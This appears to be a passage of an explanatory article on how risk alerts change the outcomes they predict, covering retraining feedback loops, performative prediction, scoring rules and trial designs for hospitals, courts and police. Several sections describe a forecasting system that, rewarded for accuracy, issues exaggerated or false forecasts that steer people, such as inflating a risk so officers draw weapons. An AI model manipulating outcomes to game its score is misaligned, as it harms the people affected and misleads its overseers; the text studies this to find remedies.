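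Retraining can have even worse results when the alert is helpful. The retrained model predicts a 12% risk for the second group. If staff respond only to risks above 15%, they stop responding and the risk returns to 20%. The next retraining restores the alert, and the one after that removes it again. In each round without the alert, 40 more people are harmed.

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) describes the general problem. A new score trained on outcomes that the old score influenced is miscalibrated once it replaces the old one. With repeated retraining, the score can settle at a value that predicts its own effect, as in the harmful example, or swing between two values, as in the helpful one. One remedy is to retrain on outcomes from a group of people for whom nobody uses the score, but those people go without any help it would have brought them.

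The harmful loop can be hard to see even over many model updates. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated it with data on 31,269 intensive-care patients, about 10% of whom died. In the simulation, whenever the model wrongly predicted death, doctors switched the patient to palliative care and the patient died. The mistake then entered the next set of training data as a correct prediction. Wrong predictions of survival did not become correct in this way, because those patients died despite treatment.

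At first, the model wrongly flagged 20% of survivors. If 900 of 1,000 patients would survive, it falsely predicts 180 deaths. When the simulated doctors believe all 180 predictions, the records contain 280 deaths instead of 100. After each update, the researchers reset the threshold to keep the error rate in the available records at 20%. But among patients whose records the loop had not altered, the share of wrongly flagged survivors kept rising over dozens of updates, while the AUC hardly changed.

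This simulation is extreme because it assumes doctors trust the model completely, and few would stop treating a patient only because a model predicted death. The error grew much more slowly when the simulated doctors were more sceptical. It also grew more slowly when the updates included older records, and fastest when they used only the newest. In a version that followed the data year by year, a model left unchanged since 1997 eventually ranked patients better than one updated with records its own errors had altered. A model updated with unaltered records did better than both, so never updating a model is a poor solution too. A later paper by the same group, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), warned that updates can amplify a model's errors unless developers work to prevent it.

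*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) gives a more realistic estimate. It studied CHARTwatch, which has predicted deterioration on the medical wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since October 2020. The researchers surveyed clinicians, reviewed the charts for 100 consecutive alerts, and used the results to simulate retraining. In the simulation closest to the hospital's experience, they gave each alert a 10% chance of saving the patient. Each retraining changed the AUC by less than 2%, but the changes added up over time.

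That is reassuring about how well the model ranks patients, but the Toronto result is measured by AUC, which barely changed in the earlier simulation even as false alarms multiplied. The hospital also had a different problem from the simulated intensive-care unit, because a successful CHARTwatch alert is recorded in the training data as a false alarm, like the sepsis alerts described earlier.

Colacci and colleagues found that, before retraining, it may help to remove flagged patients who did not deteriorate, because the alert may have saved them. But this also removes many patients whose alerts were false alarms. In the example with two groups, it would remove all 440 people in the second group who escaped harm, leaving only the 60 who didn't. Older data and similar patients without alerts would reduce the distortion in practice, but the method still tends to exaggerate the danger.

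### Forecasts that make themselves true

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) provided the framework that most later researchers use for these problems. Under this framework, developers have to judge a model's accuracy by the outcomes that follow when people use it, not by a fixed set of past outcomes.

Suppose police officers approach a call with weapons drawn if its stated risk of violence is above 30%, and violence follows in 95% of these approaches and 10% of ordinary ones. (These numbers are invented, and far more extreme than any in the studies of police described earlier.) Forecasts of 10% and 95% would both be perfectly calibrated, because each leads officers to take the approach that produces the predicted rate of violence. We therefore couldn't determine which forecast a department should use by checking calibration on calls like these.

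A common measure of accuracy does distinguish them. If the forecast is *p* and violence really follows with probability *q*, then:

expected squared error = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

A forecast's error has two parts, the forecaster's mistake and the unavoidable error from chance. When a forecast comes true, only the error from chance remains.

| Forecast | Officers' approach | Real risk of violence | Expected squared error |
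|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Ordinary | 10% | 0.0900 |
| 95% | Weapons drawn | 95% | 0.0475 |

A reward for accuracy favours the forecast with the smaller error, which here is the one that brings about the violence. The reward favours whichever outcome is easier to predict, good or bad, and near-certain violence is easier to predict than occasional violence. If drawn weapons led to violence 60% of the time, a true forecast of 60% would have an error of 0.24, and the same reward would favour the peaceful forecast.

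Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the outcomes it produces would leave it unchanged. They call it performatively optimal if no other model would be more accurate when each is judged on the outcomes it produces. In the police example, the 10% and 95% forecasts are both stable, but only the 95% forecast is optimal. With ordinary retraining, the result depends on the department's first forecast. A first forecast of 20% leads to records showing 10% violence, and the forecast then stays at 10%. A first forecast of 40% leads to 95%.

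Retraining converges on a stable model if the loss function, which measures the model's errors, meets certain conditions and outcomes are not too sensitive to small changes in the model. Officers who change their approach abruptly at 30% violate the second condition. Retraining still converges in this example, but in other cases it may never converge.

If a warning works, every possible forecast may turn out to be wrong. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* gives the example of a route planner that recommends the fastest road to so many drivers that the road becomes congested. The same problem would arise if half of all police calls would end in violence, but the department sends a negotiator when the stated risk is above 30%, which lowers the risk to 10%. A forecast of 50% is then too high because the department sends a negotiator, and a forecast of 10% is too low because it doesn't.

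A forecaster can still be calibrated by choosing at random between two nearly equal forecasts. Suppose half the calls get a forecast of 30% and the other half get 30.1%. Violence follows in 50% of the first half, where no negotiator comes, and in 10% of the second, where one does. The overall rate is 30%, which matches the forecasts to the nearest percentage point. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* proves that a method of this general kind always exists, however people react to the forecasts, and that a computer can find it efficiently. This answers Morgenstern's old worry about economic forecasts.

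But the result also gives reason to be cautious about calibration as a goal. In the negotiator example, forecasting 31% for every call would be badly calibrated, but it would lead to a negotiator going to every call, which would reduce violence from 30% of calls to 10%. The calibrated forecasts are also nearly identical, so they don't distinguish dangerous calls from safe ones. Perdomo shows that forecasts can pass every calibration test and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

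### How a reward for accuracy can encourage exaggeration

Rewarding accuracy can also lead a forecaster to prefer a false forecast to a true one. Suppose the real risk is 60% plus a fifth of the stated risk, which fits an example in the 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues. Only a forecast of 75% matches the risk it produces, since 60% plus a fifth of 75% is 75%. Its expected squared error is 0.1875. A forecast of 83% raises the real risk to about 77%, so it is wrong by more than six points, but its expected squared error is only 0.183. The higher forecast makes violence slightly more likely and therefore easier to predict, which lowers the expected error by more than the exaggeration raises it.

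Retraining would not cause this exaggeration, because each new model is fitted to the last set of outcomes as if a new forecast would not change them. If the first forecast were 50%, the next ones would be 70%, 74% and 74.8%, approaching 75%. A forecaster gains from exaggerating only if its reward takes account of how the forecast changes the outcome.

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) showed that this problem is general. A scoring rule gives a forecaster points based on the forecast and what happened. It is strictly proper if, when the forecast doesn't affect the event, only stating one's true belief earns the highest expected score. One such rule is based on squared error, and another is equivalent to the standard training objective for language models. For every strictly proper rule, the researchers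 found situations where the forecast affects the event and the best-scoring forecast is not the true one. Under fairly mild mathematical conditions, the best-scoring and true forecasts almost never match exactly.

The errors can be substantial. In 948 simulated situations with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the real probabilities, on a scale where a certain but completely wrong forecast would be about 1.4 away. The researchers generated these toy situations at random, so we can't infer from this figure how far off a real risk score would be.

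Most of the risk scores described in earlier sections come from models trained on stored records, so training doesn't reward the models for changing what happens next. But people can unintentionally introduce such a reward when they choose between systems by accuracy. Suppose a police department tests two systems, one of which gives a call like the one above a 10% risk and the other 95%, and each produces the outcomes it predicts. If the department keeps the system with the smaller squared error, it will choose the 95% system, which causes violence, even though neither system's developers intended this. A company that continually trained a forecasting system on the accuracy of its published forecasts would create the same incentive more directly.

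### Changing how forecasters earn their score

A better scoring rule might help. For events with two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues designed rules under which the best-scoring forecast comes as close to the truth as the designer wants. The rules work only if there is a known limit on how much a small change in the forecast can change the outcome. No such limit exists if officers draw their weapons whenever the forecast is above 30%, because a tiny increase past that threshold can sharply change the outcome.

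The rules also require impractical rewards, which have to vary enormously with the probability to guarantee very accurate forecasts. In the researchers' example, a human forecaster would earn millions of dollars near a probability of two thirds and a few cents near one half. The researchers also proved that no proper scoring rule can make the error as small as we like for events with more than two outcomes, such as a police encounter that could end peacefully, in a struggle or in a shooting.

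When several forecasts would each come true if published, a rule that guarantees a true forecast still leaves open which one the forecaster will give. In one example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run like the one in Merton's parable, and readers react so that forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all come true. Squared error gives 10% and 90% the same score, so the forecaster has no reason to prefer the forecast that makes a run less likely. Rules specially designed to produce true forecasts favour the one with the highest or the lowest probability. A designer could presumably make the rule favour the safer forecast, but the forecaster would then have a stake in the outcome as well as in honesty. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, found a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in a model that includes audits, again for events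 with two outcomes.

In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed scoring AI systems that answer questions only on forecasts that nobody has read. In the police example, the department could choose one call in twenty at random, hide the forecasts for those calls from the officers, and score only those forecasts. The officers would respond as usual, and violence would follow in 10% of the calls. A forecast of 10% would have an expected squared error of 0.09, compared with 0.81 for a forecast of 95%, so the system would now get a much better score for the forecast that doesn't cause violence.

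However, these forecasts estimate only Y(0), the outcome without the alert, and not what will happen if the officers act on the forecast. Y(0) is often more useful, because it shows who needs help. But if a forecast of a 50% risk brings in a negotiator, it will still look wrong afterwards to anyone who doesn't know that it assumes no alert. The method also requires withholding a warning from officers who may be driving towards a real gun. If violence is rare, collecting enough scores may take a long time.

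### Separate forecasts for each response

A forecaster can instead predict what will happen under each possible response. For the police call, the forecast would be a 10% risk of violence with an ordinary approach and a 95% risk with weapons drawn. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves that a correct forecast of this kind always exists if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response. In the negotiator problem, where no single forecast could be right, the forecaster can state a 50% risk without a negotiator and a 10% risk with one.

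The condition may fail in real encounters. An officer who has just read "95%" might keep an ordinary distance and leave the gun holstered, but still react faster to a sudden movement. The forecast would then affect the outcome in a way that "ordinary approach" doesn't capture.

Forecasters can also have an incentive to misstate risks, because only the forecast for the response people choose can be checked. Suppose officers always choose the approach with the lower stated risk. Honest forecasts lead them to approach in the ordinary way, and the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.09. If the forecaster instead states a 99% risk for the ordinary approach and 95% for drawn weapons, the officers draw their weapons. Violence follows in 95% of these calls, the expected error falls to 0.0475, and nobody discovers that the 99% was false. The researchers describe the same trick with traffic, where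 a forecaster who finds one road hard to predict can announce a terrible jam there so that all the drivers take a road that is easier to predict.

Boeken and colleagues proved that ordinary scoring rules can't rule out such manipulation in general, but they offer two alternatives. One is to reward the forecaster for how well things turn out for the person who acts on the forecast, with a small bonus for accuracy. In the police example, the forecaster might earn one point if the call ends peacefully and up to half a point for accuracy. Honest forecasts then earn about 1.36 points on average, and manipulative ones earn about 0.53. The bonus must be smaller than the difference between the responses' average outcome scores, or accuracy could again outweigh the harm. The method works only if officers choose the response that the reward treats as best and the reward includes everything that matters.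 If it counted only a lack of violence, a system would earn nothing for reporting that a calm-looking approach left a victim inside the house without help.

Their other solution is to subtract the part of the squared error that comes from chance, *q*(1 − *q*), which the department can estimate after many similar calls. The honest forecast of 10% and the true forecast of 95% then both have an expected error of zero, so the forecaster neither gains nor loses by making violence predictable. Forecasts for responses that nobody chooses still go untested. Testing them would require officers to choose each response at least occasionally, and no department should draw weapons at random to check a forecast.

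Boeken and colleagues also mention a 2025 proposal by Hudson in which several forecasters take part in a zero-sum competition. A forecaster then gains little by making an outcome easier to predict, because its rivals benefit just as much.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to remove the incentive from training altogether. They propose an AI system that learns to explain a fixed set of data. Developers never reward it, or choose between versions of it, based on what happens after it gives an answer. This would rule out the police department's method of comparing two live systems. Under a set of assumptions, they prove that training is very unlikely to produce a predictor that causes serious harm through many coordinated false answers.

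Honest answers can still do harm. If the fixed data came from years when officers drew their weapons on such calls, 95% would be an honest estimate, and officers who acted on it would keep it true. The proposal therefore includes a separate safeguard that estimates how much an answer would raise the risk of harm compared with giving no answer. In the police example, publishing the forecast raises the probability of violence from 10% to 95%, a 171-fold increase in the odds, so the safeguard would presumably withhold it.

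To do so, it would have to predict correctly how officers react to a forecast, and it might not be able to learn this from data in which every call came with a forecast. The proof doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes caused by a lack of data. The design is also incomplete. For example, Bengio and colleagues specify what should be achieved when preparing the training data, but don't provide a finished algorithm for doing it.

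### Detecting the influence of a prediction

All these remedies are easier to choose if developers know that predictions affect the outcome in the first place. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose finding out before anyone trains or deploys a model. Researchers assign "high risk" and "low risk" predictions at random and compare the outcomes. If harm follows with probability α₀ after one prediction and α₁ after the other, they need at least this many cases in each group:

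N = 3.84 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

The number 3.84 is the usual threshold for statistical significance. The formula gives 144 cases per group for risks of 20% and 30%, but about 38,000 for risks of 0.1% and 0.15%, which might be more realistic for a police shooting. A reliable study would need even more cases, because at these sizes the expected difference only just reaches significance, and the study would miss the effect about half the time. Gower-Winter and Krempl call the combinations of risks that a study is too small to tell apart "regions of indistinguishability".

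Random predictions do little harm in film recommendations, but a false forecast of violence could get someone shot. The simple version of the test also assumes that a prediction affects everyone in the same way, so it could miss a warning that protects some people and endangers just as many others.

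## Which studies can show what a warning did?

Nobody can observe how a flagged patient would have done under usual care, so researchers have to estimate it from other patients' outcomes. The main difference between study designs is how researchers choose those patients.

### Outcomes that nobody records

Institutions also record some outcomes only for the cases that someone chose to examine or treat in a certain way. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). A court, for example, learns whether a defendant would skip a hearing only if a judge releases them. Medical researchers have long called a similar problem verification bias, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). If only patients with suspicious symptoms get the definitive test, the records can't show how many others had the disease. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023)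 notes that in child protection, some data show foster care placement only for reports that staff screened in.

In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes facing the problem while advising a company that made small loans. When the software would have refused a loan that a loan officer had granted, the repayment records showed which decision was right, but there were no repayments to check when the officer had refused a loan that the software would have granted.

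Researchers can still work out a range for the default rate. Suppose the software would approve 100 applicants, and loan officers approved only 70 of them, of whom 7 defaulted. If the other 30 would all have repaid, the default rate among the software's approvals is 7%, and if none would have, it is 37%. The 30 might not have defaulted at the same 10% rate as the 70, because the officers may have refused them for reasons that aren't in the file. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives ranges for situations like this, and gives exact figures only under stronger assumptions, including that the recorded information accounts for which outcomes are missing.

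### Running the software silently

Hospitals can test an alert in a silent trial, or shadow mode, in which the software calculates scores that nobody sees. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS evaluation in which software assessed chest X-rays without showing its results to radiologists or other clinicians.

A silent trial compares the scores with what happens under usual care. Nobody responds to them, so the AUC and calibration measure how well the scores predict the risk that existed anyway, as accuracy statistics should. For the same reason, a silent trial can't measure the response effect. *From algorithms to action* argues that larger datasets and better algorithms can't solve this problem, because the missing information is what a change in treatment would do.

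Usual care also includes whatever staff already do for these patients. A group may have low scores only because nurses watch it closely, and watching those patients less because their scores are low would be a mistake.

Silent trials are still a sensible first step because they can expose a bad model before it affects anyone. McCradden of the University of Adelaide, who leads a project on guidelines for silent trials, would like the trials to become mandatory, according to the university's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

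The hospital can compare outcomes before and after it switches the alert on, but the difference shows the alert's effect only if nothing else changed. Other changes included the pandemic during the Saudi sepsis trial and the staff training in New Jersey. A comparison group from the same months accounts for changes that affected everyone, but not for those that affected only one group.

### Showing only some of the alerts

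A stronger design is to let the software flag cases as usual, then randomly choose which alerts the responder sees. The cases with shown alerts and those with hidden alerts were all flagged, so the comparison avoids the usual difference in risk between flagged and unflagged cases. Random assignment also makes the two groups alike on average, so any difference in their real outcomes is the response effect.

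Hiding half of the alerts would have exposed the problem with the four invented police departments in the first section. In the department with the best alert, officers used force equally often in flagged and unflagged calls, so the alert looked worthless. With half of the alerts hidden, they would have used force in 5% of the flagged calls with hidden alerts and 2% of those with visible ones. In the department where a random alert provoked force, the figures would have been 2% with hidden alerts and 5% with visible ones.

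But they would also have been 2% and 5% in the department whose officers did nothing differently on flagged calls except file fuller reports. Hiding alerts at random can't separate a change in what happened from a change in what officers wrote down. To tell these apart, researchers need an outcome that officers don't record themselves.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues studied a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, who saw a risk score and a recommendation in a randomly chosen subset of hearings on whether to require cash bail. They wanted to know whether the software helped the judge tell who would commit a crime or miss a court date if released without bail. They couldn't observe what defendants who had to post bail would have done without it, but because the hearings were randomised, they could still compare the judge's decisions with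 and without the software.

For example, suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, and the judge requires bail from 300. Of the 700 released without bail, 140 commit a crime in the group without scores and 120 in the group with scores. Nobody knows how many of the 300 would have committed a crime if released without bail. But because defendants were assigned to the groups at random, about the same number in each group would have done so if everyone had been released without bail. With scores, the judge must therefore have required bail from about 20 more people who would have committed a crime without it, and from about 20 fewer who would not have.

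In the real trial, the judge's decision differed from the software's recommendation in about 30% of cases when the judge had not seen the recommendation and 25% when the judge had. Seeing the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions measurably more accurate. The recommendations were often harsher than the judge's decisions, and following them automatically would have led to more unnecessary bail.

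This method assumes that the score affects defendants only through the bail decision. That could be false if a judge told a defendant about the score. The assumption would be hard to defend for police alerts, because an alert can affect how officers react as well as which approach they choose. Researchers can avoid the assumption by comparing how the calls end.

### How alerts can affect the comparison group

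A team that has seen some alerts may also behave differently when it doesn't see one. Nurses may learn from the alerts which signs to look for, but they may also start to assume that a patient without an alert is safe. In the invented example below, 10% of high-risk patients came to harm before the hospital had any alerts, and 8% come to harm when staff see an alert.

| How staff treat patients whose alerts are hidden | Harm with visible alerts | Harm with hidden alerts | Estimated effect, in points |
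|---|---|---|---|
| As they did before the hospital had alerts | 8% | 10% | −2 |
| Better, because they have learned the signs | 8% | 9% | −1 |
| Worse, because they assume no alert means no danger | 8% | 11% | −3 |

Compared with having no alerts at all, the benefit is two points in every row. The trial gets this right only in the first.

The same problem could hide a self-fulfilling warning. If officers hear about weapons on every shift, they may start approaching all calls with their own weapons ready. They would then use more force whether or not a particular alert was visible, and the trial would show no difference.

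Grimon and Mills guarded against this in their Colorado trial. Workers knew that hidden scores were unavailable because of the trial, so a missing score gave them no reason to think a family was safe. The researchers also checked whether children without scores did worse on days when more of the other families had them, since the scores could have drawn workers' attention away. They found no sign of this, or of workers learning from the scores as the trial went on.

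### Randomising whole teams

Researchers can avoid much of this by randomising wards, police stations or teams, so that some never see alerts during the trial. The comparison then includes what staff learn from alerts and any care they take away from unflagged cases. The comparison can still fail if staff or patients move between teams, as patients did in the heart-ward trial, or if researchers change a team's assignment too often. Grimon and Mills contrast their trial, which kept each family in one group, with one by Fitzpatrick and colleagues that randomised teams by the day. In that trial, a family could be in a different group the next time someone reported it.

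Rare outcomes require large trials. Suppose officers normally use force in 2% of flagged calls, and a police department wants to detect a rise to 2.5%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false positive if there is no effect. If chance decides separately for each call, the number of flagged calls in each group must be at least:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

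With p₁ = 0.02 and p₂ = 0.025, this comes to about 13,800 calls per group. If the software flags one call in ten, the department has to handle about 276,000 calls to fill both groups.

Randomising teams requires more calls, because calls handled by the same team tend to be alike. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, measures how alike they are, from 0 (no more than any other calls) to 1 (identical). If each team handles *m* flagged calls, the required number of calls is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC. With 100 calls per team and an ICC of only 0.01, the factor is 1.99, so each group needs about 27,500 calls. With 1,000 calls per team, each group needs about 152,000. Recruiting more teams is therefore much better than following the same few for longer.

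If the department also wants to know whether alerts change what happens on unflagged calls, it has to include every call in the comparison. If alerts raise the rate of force by half a percentage point on the flagged tenth of calls, the overall rate rises by only 0.05 points. Detecting that would take about 1.25 million calls per group, even before allowing for similarities between calls handled by the same team.

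### Cases on either side of a threshold

If an institution can't randomise warnings, it may be able to make a similar comparison between people just above and just below a threshold. This design, called regression discontinuity, was also used in the Facebook and Wikipedia studies. Oldenburg, Moscoe and Bärnighausen (2016), in *Regression Discontinuity for Causal Effect Estimation in Epidemiology*, explain that these two groups should be alike, because small random errors in measurement can put someone on either side.

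*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) evaluated Epic's deterioration alert at Stanford Hospital. When a patient's score reached 65 out of 100, the alert told the nurse and doctor to meet and go through a checklist. The main analysis covered the 963 patients whose highest score was within seven points of 65.

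At the threshold score of 65, the alert reduced the share of patients who needed a rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care or treatment for a cardiac arrest by an estimated 10.4 percentage points, with a wide plausible range of 0.8 to 20.1 points. The researchers repeated the analysis with scores the software had calculated without sending alerts, and found no significant jump at 65. This makes it more likely that the alert and the meeting caused the difference.

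It is less clear that the patients were healthier. Staff decide when to call a rapid response team or transfer a patient, and a doctor already at the bedside because of an alert may see no need for the team. Deaths, which don't depend on such decisions, fell by an estimated 0.4 points, with a plausible range from a 6.4-point fall to a 5.6-point rise.

A threshold study also applies only to cases near the threshold, so Gallo and colleagues' result is weak evidence about a patient with a score of 90. The design fails if staff can adjust the inputs to push a patient over the threshold, although Gallo and colleagues found no sign of this. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) describes another problem, which arises when the model is updated during the study. The outcomes of earlier patients then affect which later patients get alerts, so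 the patients are no longer independent. The paper proposes calculating what risk the model would have given each patient if the patients had arrived in a different order.

### Chance differences and computer faults

In ordinary work, chance sometimes decides who handles a case. In Michigan, similar 911 calls reached call-takers who differed in how often they rated calls high priority. Researchers have used differences between bail judges in the same way. These comparisons show the effect on borderline cases, since every call-taker rates an obvious emergency high priority. The results are misleading if the call-takers also differ in other ways that affect the outcome.

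Computer faults can also help show what a warning did, as they did when Colorado's software failed to show some scores and Allegheny's showed wrong ones. A fault is most useful if it is unrelated to the cases it affects. If the system crashes mainly on busy nights, the cases without alerts will also be the ones that overworked staff handled. Faults are usually too brief to reveal an effect on rare harms, but they take little extra work to study if the institution records what each responder saw.

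### Keeping a group without alerts

Software and the people who use it keep changing after a trial ends. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, propose always keeping a randomly chosen group, called a holdout set, for whom nobody calculates a score. Their example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition that causes high blood pressure. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, so a model retrained on these women would underestimate the risk without aspirin. Women in the holdout set get the best care available without the score, and developers retrain the model on their outcomes.

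Women who had a score but didn't get aspirin can't stand in for a holdout set, because their doctors had some reason not to prescribe it. The holdout set also has to be the right size. If it is too small, the next model will be inaccurate, and if it is too large, too many women go without a useful score. Under simplifying assumptions, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues proved that the total loss from a well-chosen holdout set need only grow in proportion to the population to the power of two thirds. At that rate, a population 1,000 times as large would have 100 times the total loss, or a tenth as much per person.

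A holdout set could also serve as a continuing trial, since the hospital could check every year whether patients with alerts still do better than those without. It shares a weakness with any trial that hides alerts for only some of a team's patients, which is that staff may carry habits from one group to the other. Choosing new patients for each update would at least avoid leaving the same people without alerts indefinitely.

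### Estimating the missing outcomes

Institutions that have only old records can try to estimate the missing outcomes statistically. In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) used reports to a child-protection hotline to estimate how likely a child was to be reported again within six months if the agency didn't investigate.

In an invented example, an agency receives 100 reports about families with a long history and 100 about families with none. It investigates 80 of the families with a history, and 8 of the other 20 are reported again (40%). It investigates 20 of the families without a history, and 8 of the other 80 are reported again (10%). The rate among all the uninvestigated families is 16%, but 80 of those 100 families have no history. Applying each group's rate to all 100 of its families gives an overall rate of 25%, which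 is a better estimate of what would happen if the agency investigated nobody.

Coston and colleagues used a more robust version with two models. One predicts what would happen without an investigation, and the other predicts whether staff will investigate. The estimate is sound if either model is correct, so statisticians call the method doubly robust.

Neither model helps if staff acted on something that isn't in the data. If screeners investigated some families because the caller sounded terrified, the 20 uninvestigated families with a long history were probably in less danger than the other 80. The method assumes that this doesn't happen, and researchers can't test that assumption with the data. Coston and colleagues thought it might be reasonable because the records contained most of what screeners used. It may be less reasonable in Colorado, where teams complained that their software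 missed the context.

The method also needs some similar cases that staff treated differently. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, point out that fixed rules often prevent this. If a hospital phones every discharged patient whose risk index is above 10, it has no patients above 10 who went without a call. It could stop the calls for a while, but the team that makes them would then need other work, whereas a randomised trial can keep the team just as busy.

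Medical researchers increasingly build models that predict a patient's risk under each possible treatment. This approach, called prediction under intervention, produces the separate forecasts for each response described in the last section. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) explains that researchers must check whether the assumed treatment effects are right, and whether the predicted risks are accurate if those effects are right. The treatment effects are harder to check, so the paper suggests testing how much the results change if the true effects are, say, 10% or 20% larger or smaller. Keogh and Van Geloven (2024), in *Prediction Under Interventions*, developed ways to measure such a model's accuracy using records of patients who didn't all follow the treatment in question.

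These methods are much better than ignoring how people respond to an alert, but they are most useful for choosing which alert to test. Relying on an assumption nobody can check would be unwise for an alert that could get someone shot.

### Choosing an outcome

Even a randomised trial can mislead if the responders produce the outcome it measures, as police do with arrests and child-protection agencies do with removals. It is better to measure something that another institution records, such as injuries treated in hospital, or something hard to miss, such as death.

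Outside records can still reflect the alert if it changes who seeks help. Grimon and Mills checked for this by looking at hospital visits for cancer and COVID-19, which child abuse doesn't cause. If the scores had frightened parents away from hospitals, these visits should have fallen too, but they didn't. A police trial could use hospital records of injuries to officers and civilians. People who don't know which calls had visible alerts could also rate body-camera footage.

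### New Zealand's plan to score newborns

In November 2014, officials in New Zealand sent the new minister for social development, Anne Tolley, a plan to test software that predicted child abuse. The study would have scored all of the roughly 60,000 children born in 2015 and followed their records for two years to see whether the predictions came true. According to *Governing by Algorithm?* (Bukowitz and O’Loughlin, 2022), Tolley wrote "not on my watch! These are children, not lab rats" on the briefing paper and stopped the study. The papers became public in July 2015.

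Officials did not intend to withhold services from children at high risk, although Tolley believed they did. According to the Ministry of Social Development's *Predictive Modelling*, families would have received the same services as without the study, and an independent safety board could have required staff to intervene in cases of very high risk. Tim Dare, an ethicist who had reviewed the software for the ministry, made the same point and accused Tolley of "inflammatory rhetoric".

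But according to the ministry, Tolley was concerned about calculating scores in real time and doing nothing beyond the usual response. That objection doesn't depend on the misunderstanding. Officials with the scores would have been warned about the babies at highest risk. In an earlier test on old records, about four in ten of the newborns with the top 5% of scores were expected to have a confirmed finding of maltreatment by the age of ten. In a year's births, that would be about 1,200 of the 3,000 highest-scoring babies.

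But the other 1,800 would have no such finding, and nobody knew whether acting on the scores would help. A working group had advised against using the software to refer newborns to the new teams for vulnerable children, partly because there was no evidence yet that the teams did any good and partly because the teams might not have room.

The study would have been a silent trial, so it couldn't have answered that question either, but it could have shown whether the software found children whom health services were missing. Its measure of success, recorded maltreatment, was also weak. Nevil Pierse, a public health statistician who reviewed the plan, warned that much abuse goes undetected and that the model might only confirm the agency's existing biases, according to McLean's *Call to stop child abuse risk modelling study*. The other reviewer, Aron Shlonsky, found the proposal "very compelling".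 The ministry withdrew its application before an ethics committee could consider it. In RNZ's *Child abuse risk study 'ethically flawed'* (2015), the children's commissioner said that no committee would have approved it.

The ministry planned a much smaller test instead, in which social workers would judge old, anonymous cases with or without scores. Researchers would compare their decisions with those of an expert panel. The test would put no child at risk, but it could show only whether scores bring social workers closer to the experts' opinion.

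### Is it right to withhold a warning?

The main argument for withholding some alerts is that nobody knows whether they help. If the researchers in the kidney trial had switched the pop-ups on everywhere, they would have had no comparison group and probably wouldn't have noticed the higher death rate at two of the hospitals. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues add that without a holdout set, a model's errors affect everyone who receives a score, so omitting one can be unethical.

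However, some of the withheld alerts will be right. An officer may approach a man who the dispatcher knows has a gun, without being warned, and neither the officer nor the man agreed to take part in a study. If the officer is killed, the family will find little comfort in the possibility that alerts do more harm than good on average.

Withholding an alert seems easiest to justify when the alert only summarises information that responders can look up, as in Colorado, where workers could find nearly everything that went into the hidden scores. It is hardest to justify when the alert reports a specific danger that the responder has no other way of learning about, such as a caller saying that a man has a gun. Taylor's simulator is better suited to studying those messages.

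Institutions can also reduce the risk to people in a trial. If they can't introduce an alert everywhere at once, they can choose at random who gets it first, and nobody loses a warning they would otherwise have had. An independent board can stop the trial early if one group is clearly doing worse. Staff could always see the highest scores, with only the rest shown or hidden at random, but the trial would then not test warnings in the cases where they might do the most good or harm.

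### What regulators ask institutions to monitor

The American and European monitoring rules that van Amsterdam and colleagues criticise are mostly about accuracy, so a hospital could comply with them without learning whether its alert helps patients.

The rules on updating a model have differed more. When Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues wrote, the European Union required new approval for each update, as if it were a new score, while the United States was moving towards letting developers update without seeking approval. They warned that errors caused by retraining could go unnoticed under the American approach. Repeating the approval would catch those errors only if reviewers checked more than accuracy on recent records.

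Professional standards can have the same gap. The American Joint Committee on Cancer's checklist for prediction models requires developers to define the patients and predictors clearly and to test the model on outside data. *From algorithms to action* points out that a model can meet every requirement without anyone knowing whether it helps in choosing treatments.

Regulators would have to ask for different records to find out what an alert does. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) argues that recording whether staff used a model isn't enough. Clinicians may follow its advice strictly or modify it, and the hospital may be unable to carry out the treatment they choose. A hospital would therefore need to record whether staff saw the alert, what they decided, what they did and what happened to the patient. It would need the same information for patients whose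 alerts stayed hidden, including their unseen scores.

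## How should an AI advisor warn people who will act on what it says?

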